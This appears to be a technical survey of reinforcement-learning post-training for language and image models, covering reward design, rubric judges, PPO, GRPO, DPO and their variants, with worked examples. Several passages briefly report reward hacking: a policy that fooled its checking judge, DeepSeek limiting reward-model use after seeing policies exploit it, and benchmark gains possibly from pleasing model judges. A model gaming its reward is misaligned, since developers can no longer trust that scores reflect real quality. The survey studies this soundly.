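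The second goal was writing text in pictures. Each prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, and the reward compares these with the words in the picture:

$$r = \max\!\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right).$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested, and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text. A sign that reads "RESTAURENT" instead of "RESTAURANT" has one wrong letter out of ten and scores 0.9. Both formulas give partial credit, so training can favour a picture with three giraffes over one with a single giraffe even if no sample has the requested four.

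### Judge models

The simplest way to use a judge model is to ask it for a score, but the scores are often too coarse. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on 1,000 pairs of images from the MMRB2 benchmark. When the judge saw both images together, it chose the one that experts preferred in 59.4% of pairs. When it scored each image separately, it gave the preferred image the higher score in only 26.5%. Counting each tie as half a success raises this to 58.0%, which implies that the judge gave both images the same score in about 63% of pairs, and equal scores can't train a model to favour either image.

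One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability that the model assigns to the token "yes". A judge that would answer "yes" for both images might give this token a probability of 0.97 for one and 0.81 for the other.

A judge model can also answer several specific questions instead of one general question. RubricRL, an image-training method that *AutoRubric-T2I* discusses, uses a model to write a checklist for each prompt. If the prompt mentions three red apples, the checklist might cover their number, colour and placement. The reward is the fraction of items that the judge marks as satisfied. These checklists mostly cover what the prompt mentions, so they can miss errors that prompts rarely address, such as a hand with the wrong number of fingers.

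AutoRubric-T2I instead uses one list of written criteria, or *rubrics*, for all prompts. It does need some preference data, but only 256 pairs of images:

1. Gemini-3-Flash looks at each pair, explains why people preferred one image, and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B scores every image on every rule, using the probability of "yes".
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices. A penalty on large weights sets those of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
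4. Gemini examines pairs that the current list ranks wrongly and writes new rules for what it missed. The process repeats for ten rounds.

The reward for an image y and prompt x is then

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid \text{rule}_j,x,y).$$

Suppose one rule requires every requested object to be present and has a weight of 1.2, and another requires natural-looking anatomy and has a weight of 0.5. If the probabilities that the picture satisfies these rules are 0.9 and 0.4, the rules contribute 1.08 and 0.20 to the score, so a developer can see where the picture lost points.

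With rules learned from HPSv3's preference data, the method chose the preferred image in 62.5% of MMRB2 pairs, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 itself. HPSv3 did better on its own test set, with 74.0% against 63.9%. But the rules worked better as a training reward. On the long prompts of UniGenBench++, which tests how well pictures match their prompts, training on the rules raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 64.0% to 66.9%, while training on HPSv3 lowered it to 62.6%. When 30 people chose among images from four models for 20 prompts, they picked the image from the model trained on the rules 44.8% of the time. The method's main drawback is that each image needs 20 calls to the judge, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a scorer built on a vision-language model.

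### Rubrics for text

Rubrics can also score medical advice and other text with no single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such scores to train language models. Gupta and Joshi report that those models scored 35.9 on the HealthBench medical benchmark when the rubric writer had reference answers, and 32.0 without them.

A judge can make mistakes even with a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge's false-positive rate (criteria wrongly marked as satisfied) was 10.3% and its false-negative rate was 6.8%. For science, the two rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. However, a judge's accuracy does not determine how well it trains a policy. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on the RewardBench test but trained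 better policies.

*The Verification Horizon* describes rubrics for scoring websites on function, appearance, layout and ease of use. Its most elaborate judge opens the page in a browser and operates it like a user, so the score depends on how the page behaves as well as its code.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished response, so it can't be used to locate one wrong line in a long solution. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step. It can give a lower score to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, and it can distinguish between wrong attempts that an answer checker would all score 0.

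Judging a step is harder than matching an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step judgements, are wrong. Wording also affects the scores a process reward model gives. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the responses.

When Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used a process reward model to score whole answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%. They avoided this failure by using the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check. The outcome rewards are then all zero, so step scores can add information without overriding a correct answer.

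### Which goals a program can check

Some goals in image generation can be checked, as they can in mathematics and programming. Counting and text rendering are clear examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training raised the image model's counting score from 50% to 95% and its text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Some of the skill carried over to new cases. A model trained to draw two to four objects produced the right number 48% of the time when asked for five or six, compared with 13% before training.

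But these checks cover only a small part of what people want from a picture. The GenEval reward, for example, doesn't measure beauty or realism. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on it without a KL penalty, its GenEval score still reached 95%, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The checks also rely on neural networks to find objects and read letters, so they are less reliable than a proof checker.

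Although open-ended writing is text, no program can test whether a story is moving. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), another work in Gupta and Joshi's review, used judge models as the reward. One policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, partly because its outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to check the results. The division therefore lies more between goals with a definite test, such as a number or a spelling, and goals that depend on taste or intention than between text and images.

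Even a definite test may be too expensive to use as a reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models. They could measure a proposal's benefit by training a model with it, but they estimate that doing this for the 25,600 proposals in a typical run would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they used a frozen language model to predict the benefit from records of earlier experiments. They periodically tested some of the proposals it rated highly and added the results to its records. Without these updates, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

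## How a language model is updated from its rewards

After an answer receives a reward, the training algorithm uses that single number to adjust billions of weights. Methods differ in the standard they use for a good answer and in how much the model can change in one update.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward, $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)$, where θ stands for the weights. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The reward of a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change. Since the gradient of log π is ∇π/π, one can replace ∇π with π∇log π:

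$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of N answers is enough to estimate it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives

$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

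The update therefore raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the reward of the answer it belongs to. The formula does not require the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite, a person or a neural network.

The gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between answer A, with a reward of 10, and answer B, with a reward of 11, each with probability 0.5, and a single weight sets the log-odds of B. The true gradient for that weight is 0.25, but sampling B gives an estimate of 5.5 and sampling A gives −5. Each estimate is much larger in size than the true gradient and favours whichever answer was sampled, so only the average over many samples reliably favours B.

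Subtracting a *baseline* b from every reward fixes this. It doesn't change the average estimate, because the probabilities add up to one, which makes the average of ∇log π zero. With b = 10.5, the sample of B has a weight of +0.5 and the sample of A a weight of −0.5, and both give an estimate of 0.25. The *advantage*, r − b, is how much better the answer scored than expected. A good baseline is close to the policy's expected reward on that prompt, which the algorithm has to estimate.

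### PPO: a value network and a limit on each step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, became the usual algorithm for RLHF. It estimates the baseline with a *value network*, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction when that token is added. If the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.2 after a line containing an algebra mistake, the tokens in that line get a negative advantage even if the lines before it were fine.

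PPO also lets developers use each batch of answers for several updates, which matters because generating answers is slow. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the *probability ratio* of each token,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The algorithm then maximises, for each token,

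$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

When the ratio is 1, the gradient of this expression is the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping takes effect later, once updates have moved the ratio far enough from 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. If a token with a positive advantage has instead become less likely, say 0.7 times as likely as before, the gradient still acts to raise its probability, because the minimum selects the unclipped term.

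*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The value network is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while usually only the last token receives a reward.

### GRPO: comparing answers to the same question

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which replaces the value network with a simple average. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers. The advantage of answer i is

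$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{SD}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and SD(r) their standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives this advantage. The rest of the objective comes from PPO, with the KL penalty added directly:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

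Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. The penalty is $D=q-\log q-1$, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The penalty is 0.19 if the policy gives the token twice the reference model's probability, and 0.31 if it gives half.

In GRPO, a group of four answers, one correct and three wrong, might receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the correct answer three times as strongly as it pushes down the probability of tokens in a wrong answer of the same length. Because GRPO has no value network to evaluate individual steps, the update also discourages sound steps in the wrong answers and reinforces mistakes that didn't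 spoil the correct one.

If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no learning signal, although generating it took as much compute as any other. This is common for questions that are too easy or too hard. A policy that solves a problem 25% of the time will fail all four attempts in 32% of groups. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, even a group of 16 will contain no correct answer 85% of the time. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the batches in a GRPO run on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had no variation in reward within 100 steps.

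The original GRPO run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with a reward model scoring 64 answers to each question. The trained model solved 88.2% of the GSM8K school problems and 51.7% of the harder MATH set, more than any open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time.

### DPO: learning from stored pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, needs no sampling during training, no value network and no separate reward model. It starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, π\* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

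$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the uncomputable term with Z(x) cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy being trained turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

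where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, reducing it to 0.13 requires the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. That sounds extreme, but for answers of 200 tokens it amounts to a shift of about 10% per token. The loss depends only on this relative shift, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

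*DeepSeekMath* classifies these methods by the weight each gives to ∇log π. Supervised training gives every token of a human-selected answer a weight of 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives a weight of 1 to the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones. DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, and GRPO gives every answer a positive or negative weight that depends on its score. The scheme treats the source of the answers as a separate choice. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling from the current policy and from the original one gave similar results early in training, but sampling from the current policy worked much better later. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO experiments, described earlier, also found that newly generated pairs worked better than stored ones.

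### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a large model could improve when its reward came from checking its final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no supervised training on instructions or worked solutions. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model with 671 billion parameters. A small router network selects which groups of parameters (the experts) process each token, so only 37 billion are active at a time.

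The reward for R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts. One checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

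During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the result and the format. Part of the increase came from DeepSeek doubling the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and answer length jumped. The base model's pretraining data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. A later section discusses how much of the ability the base model already had.

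R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised training and reinforcement learning:

| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Supervised training on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
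| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Supervised training on the model's best answers and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first reinforcement-learning stage added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the answers easier to read but slightly less accurate. The third stage used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Some of the large gain on AlpacaEval may come from learning to write answers that model judges rate highly, since the helpfulness reward model was trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments of pairs of answers and AlpacaEval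 also uses a model as its judge.

### Repairs to GRPO

Other researchers found that the published recipe left a lot out. According to *LambdaPO* (2026), a plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 on AIME, compared with 47 for DeepSeek. In March 2025, a team at ByteDance released DAPO, which made four changes to GRPO and dropped the KL penalty. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DAPO scored 50 with half the training steps.

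The first change, *clip-higher*, addresses a loss of randomness known as entropy collapse. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before clipping stops it, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual choices gain little even when they work, and the policy soon writes nearly the same answer every time. Clip-higher raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone. (DeepSeek had found a related fix. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage it set ε to 10, which lets a good token become 11 times as likely.)

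*Dynamic sampling* discards groups whose answers all have the same reward and samples other questions until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this as a condition on the objective that the number of correct answers must be more than 0 and less than G. DAPO's third change is to average over all the tokens in the group together, so each token counts equally. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer first, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty is 0.0058 per token for 100 tokens but only 0.00058 for 1,000. DAPO's fourth change handles answers that reach the length limit by penalising excessive length separately. A checker would otherwise mark these answers as plain failures.

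Dr. GRPO, also from March 2025, removes the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, as the comparison of formulas in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows. The standard deviation is small when a question is very easy or very hard, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages most on those questions. If one of 16 answers is correct, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues dropped this division when training their proposal-writing model because they had already put the rewards for different tasks on a common scale and wanted to preserve the differences in spread between groups.

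GSPO came from the developers of the Qwen models in July 2025 and addresses a problem with mixture-of-experts models. After an update, the router may send the same token to different experts, and the token's probability can then jump for reasons that have little to do with the reward. GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer,

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

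and clips that. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes five times as likely and the rest stay the same, $s_i$ is only 1.0016. CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 model, keeps the separate tokens but changes what clipping does. It caps the weight of a token instead of dropping the token from the update, so that rare tokens still contribute, as *APPO* (2026) explains.

Other fixes are needed because developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. This makes the ratio wrong even before training changes the weights. Truncated importance sampling reweights each token by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap. Masked importance sampling leaves out tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. Routing replay records which experts processed each token during generation and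 uses the same ones in training.

Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, measured which of these methods became standard by tracing the code of seven open-source training frameworks up to October 2026. Of 1,598 papers since January 2025 that proposed a general reinforcement-learning method, only 37 had reached even one framework. The most widely included methods were:

| Method | Fault it addresses | Frameworks (of 7) |
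|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher (DAPO) | Entropy collapse | 7 |
| GSPO | Unstable mixture-of-experts training, extreme ratios | 7 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | Groups with no signal | 6 |
| Dr. GRPO | Length bias | 6 |
| CISPO | Entropy collapse | 6 |
| Truncated importance sampling | Mismatch between generation and training | 6 |
| Masked importance sampling | Mismatch between generation and training | 6 |
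| Token-level averaging (DAPO) | Length bias | 5 |
| Overlong filtering and penalty (DAPO) | Noise from cut-off answers | 5 |
| Routing replay | Unstable mixture-of-experts training, mismatch between generation and training | 5 |

Most of these are optional settings, and Pan's data don't show how often people use them. Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. According to the reports, six of the models were trained with at least one of the widely included methods, and four were trained without the KL term. No two laboratories seem to use exactly the same training method.

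The benefit of the changes is hard to see in small experiments. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B-Base went from 34.8% to 49.6% with GRPO, 51.1% with DAPO and 51.0% with Dr. GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 37.3% to 48.5%, 46.8% and 47.1%, in the same order. GRPO was thus the worst of the three on the first model and the best on the second. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem moves the score on either by 3.3 points. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), DAPO, GSPO and CISPO finished within three points of each other on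 a medical benchmark. The changes may still be useful, because Pan notes that most of the widely included ones address failures of long or large runs, which experiments of this size may never reach.

### A large training run in 2026

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a large training run. The larger of its two models, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. After a short stage of supervised training, Xiaomi trained Pro with GRPO on a mixture of tasks, 68% of them in programming. The rest included general tool use, visual design and computer security. Most tasks require the model to act as an agent, reading files, running commands and looking at the results over many turns before it receives a reward.

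Each training step used 512 answers for R1-Zero and about 25,000 for Pro, which made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. Pro's attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, so one step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The run cost $2.6 million. Generation took 43.8% of the compute, updating the weights took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model, Flash, improved from 48.7 to 65.7 in a run that cost $0.9 million.

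At this scale, waiting for the slowest attempt would leave much of the hardware idle. Xiaomi's system stops generation once it has a full batch, updates the weights, and lets the unfinished attempts continue under the new policy. One attempt can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model. The system records the probability the model gave each token when generating it, and uses that probability to compute the ratio. It allows ratios from 0.2 to 5, a far wider range than is usual in PPO, and adjusts these limits during training to keep the policy's randomness at a normal level.

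When Xiaomi trained the router along with the rest of the model, the busiest expert's load in one layer grew from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and the share of nearly unused experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring only the router's original weights returned the load balance almost to its initial level without changing benchmark performance. The damage was therefore in the router, not the experts, so Xiaomi froze the router for the final run.

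Xiaomi also changed the advantages. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is clumsy, and plain GRPO rewards both equally. For most of the programming tasks, a second model compares the attempts in a group and moves advantage from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so that each has an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the second model gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. Their total stays at 1, so it still balances the negative advantages of the failing attempts. The full method also caps the rescaling and centres the advantages again. In a smaller comparison with Flash, attempts without this adjustment quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the pass rate was hard to keep improving. With the adjustment, the pass rate was still improving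 at step 52.

Training also carried over to unfamiliar *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. Xiaomi trained on four simple harnesses and tested on three others, where the average DeepSWE score rose from about 50% to 66%. Smaller projects use agent-style training too. Tan let the model see the verifier's error messages and try again, and training in this setting raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1% on a filtered set of tasks.

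These results show steady gains from more reinforcement learning, but they come from a single starting point for each model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fits a scaling law for how pretraining changes the learning curve in reinforcement learning. Earlier work it reviews found that gains from post-training can level off as compute for both stages grows.

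### On-policy distillation

A reward for the finished answer is very little information for an attempt of 100,000 tokens. *On-policy distillation* gives feedback on every token by using a second model as a teacher. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer. The teacher doesn't write anything, but computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens in the same place. In the version closest to reinforcement learning, the advantage of token n is

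$$A_n=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_n)-\log p_{\text{student}}(y_n),$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the prompt and the student's earlier tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. The update is then the same policy gradient as before. Another version compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives more information per token.

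Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which is how DeepSeek passed R1's reasoning on to smaller models. The student therefore never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this because the text comes from the student, but it needs a teacher that is better at the task.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues used the same model as both teacher and student, and showed the reference solution only to the teacher. On Qwen3-1.7B, after the same number of training steps, the method beat GRPO on all the mathematics benchmarks they compared, with its answers capped at 1,024 tokens instead of 16,000. Without a correction, much of the training signal came from words that reflect style more than mathematics, so the researchers limited how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute. The method requires worked solutions or at least known answers, whereas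 GRPO can learn from any reward.

Xiaomi used on-policy distillation after reinforcement learning to combine several teachers in one model. Some teachers had learned from rewards, and others from demonstrations in areas such as game development and scientific research, where Xiaomi could not build a reliable reward. Long tasks are difficult for the demonstration-trained teachers because a student that has been making mistakes for 50 turns reaches situations that were not in their training data. Xiaomi therefore started the student from a recorded history and had it write only the next turn, which the teacher scored. On DeepSWE, the finished models scored 71.9 and 67.9, close to their results at the end of reinforcement learning.

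## Multimodal models that read images or draw them token by token

A language model needs only a small addition to read images. A separate network, the *vision encoder*, turns the picture into a series of vectors, and an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The model then processes the image tokens together with the words of the question and answers in text.

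The training algorithm stays the same when the model reads images. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x_t,x_v)$ instead of $\pi(y\mid x)$, where $x_t$ is the text of the prompt and $x_v$ the image tokens. The sampled answer $y$ is still text, so GRPO's group comparison, probability ratios and clipping work as before. The image tokens are only input, so they get no advantage. Developers can train the vision encoder along with the language model or freeze it.

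*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, found that the KL divergence from the reference model usually grows faster in image-reading models than in text-only ones. Penalising this divergence noticeably limited the model's improvement, so the developers dropped the penalty. They kept DAPO's clip-higher, but found that training was more stable when they averaged the loss within each answer first rather than over all tokens. They had more trouble scoring answers about pictures accurately.

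### Preference training against invented details

Early work on these models tried to reduce *hallucination*, or describing things that aren't in the picture. For example, a model may mention a fork next to a plate when there is no fork, because the two often appear together in its training data. LLaVA-RLHF, released in September 2023, used standard RLHF with PPO. Its annotators compared about 10,000 pairs of answers, paying attention to invented details. Because a reward model can also misread a picture, the developers gave the reward model extra facts, such as human-written captions, to check the answers against.

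For RLHF-V, released in December 2023, annotators corrected the faulty parts of an answer and left the rest alone. The corrections show which phrases were wrong, information that a choice between two whole answers doesn't provide. The model was then trained on pairs of original and corrected answers, using a version of DPO that gives more weight to the changed words. With 1,400 corrected answers, this reduced the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%.

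### Answers and boxes that a program can check

By 2025, research had largely turned to verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics problems with diagrams. Geometry3K, one of the most common training sets, has 2,100 training problems, each with a figure, a question and a known answer. The checker scores answers the same way it does for text-only problems.

Locating an object, or *grounding*, needs a different check. The model writes the coordinates of a box around the object, and the checker measures how well it overlaps with a reference box. The usual measure is *intersection over union*:

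$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one box}}.$$

Suppose the reference box is 40 pixels wide and 30 high, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 1,200, and they share a region of 30 × 30 = 900. Together they cover 1,200 + 1,200 − 900 = 1,500, so the IoU is 900/1,500 = 0.6.

In the GLM models, the reward is the share of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the box in the example counts as correct, and moving it to the exact position would not raise the reward. At 0.7, it counts as a miss. When there are several objects, the checker must also match each predicted box to an object. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses bipartite matching, which pairs predicted and reference boxes one to one, so a single box can't count for two objects.

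Other visual tasks need their own checkers. These are some of the rewards in the GLM report:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | Numbers must match within a tolerance; other answers need an exact match or a judge model's approval |
| Reading text in images | 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes above the IoU threshold |
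| Choosing an action on a screen | Correct action, plus box overlap |
| Questions about long documents | A judge model compares the meaning with the reference answer |

Whether two answers count as equal can depend on the task. "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem, but one of them is wrong if the task is to copy the text in a picture. The developers also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank questions, because lucky guesses add noise to the reward.

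### How much scores improve

*CARE What Fails* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several training algorithms on the same set of about 49,300 prompts with charts, diagrams and other images. Each run starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-reading model with 7 billion parameters, and the results are averages of six benchmark scores for mathematics and university-level questions. Before this training, the model averages 45.1%. Training with GRPO raises the average to 46.0%, DAPO to 48.3% and GSPO to 49.9%. CARE, the method the paper introduces, reaches 50.6%.

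CARE makes more use of wrong answers. It compares the correct answer that has the shortest reasoning with the wrong answers whose reasoning is most similar, so the update concentrates on near misses. It then adds a note to one wrong answer saying that the reasoning failed, and lets the model try again. A correct new attempt replaces the wrong one. On the 3-billion-parameter version, GRPO scored 63.5% on the MathVista benchmark, the comparison of near misses alone raised this to 65.3%, and adding the second attempt raised it to 66.5%. At 7 billion parameters, CARE's average score is 4.6 points higher than GRPO's, but GSPO, which only changes the probability ratio, achieves most of that gain.

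Training on images can also improve performance on text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that was tested on text benchmarks after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2. The developers suggest that practice at counting and at reading text in images also helps the model extract structured information from text.

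### Whether the model learns from the images

A model may score higher on visual problems because it reads the images more accurately, reasons better about what it has read, or guesses better from the question. One way to check is to train the model without the images and test it with them.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K. They trained separate copies for 100 steps with the real images, with captions instead, with no images, or with plain grey rectangles. The vision encoder was frozen. The table shows accuracy on new problems, averaged over three runs of each kind:

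| Training | Tested with the image | Tested without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real images | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Captions | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| No images | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Grey rectangles | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Training on grey rectangles produced about half the gain of training on real images. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%. The share was still about half on questions where the starting model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the result. All the trained models needed the image at test time, but much of their improvement didn't come from seeing real images in training.

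Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran similar experiments and also tried pairing each question with a random image from the dataset. Accuracy dipped at first, then rose substantially. In some cases, training on corrupted data beat normal training, and the larger model benefited more. Removing the question text gave no clear advantage over removing the image, even though many geometry diagrams show the given lengths and mark the unknown one.

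The way the reward reaches the tokens helps explain these results. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, divide an answer into a description of the image, p, and the reasoning that follows, r. For a question q and image I, its probability is

$$\pi(p,r\mid q,I)=\pi(p\mid q,I)\;\pi(r\mid p,q).$$

The description and the reasoning receive the same reward, so if the model misreads an angle but still gets the right number, the update makes the misreading more likely. Rewarding the description separately would correct it, but wouldn't force the model to use it in its reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore add a few complete solutions from a stronger model to each group.

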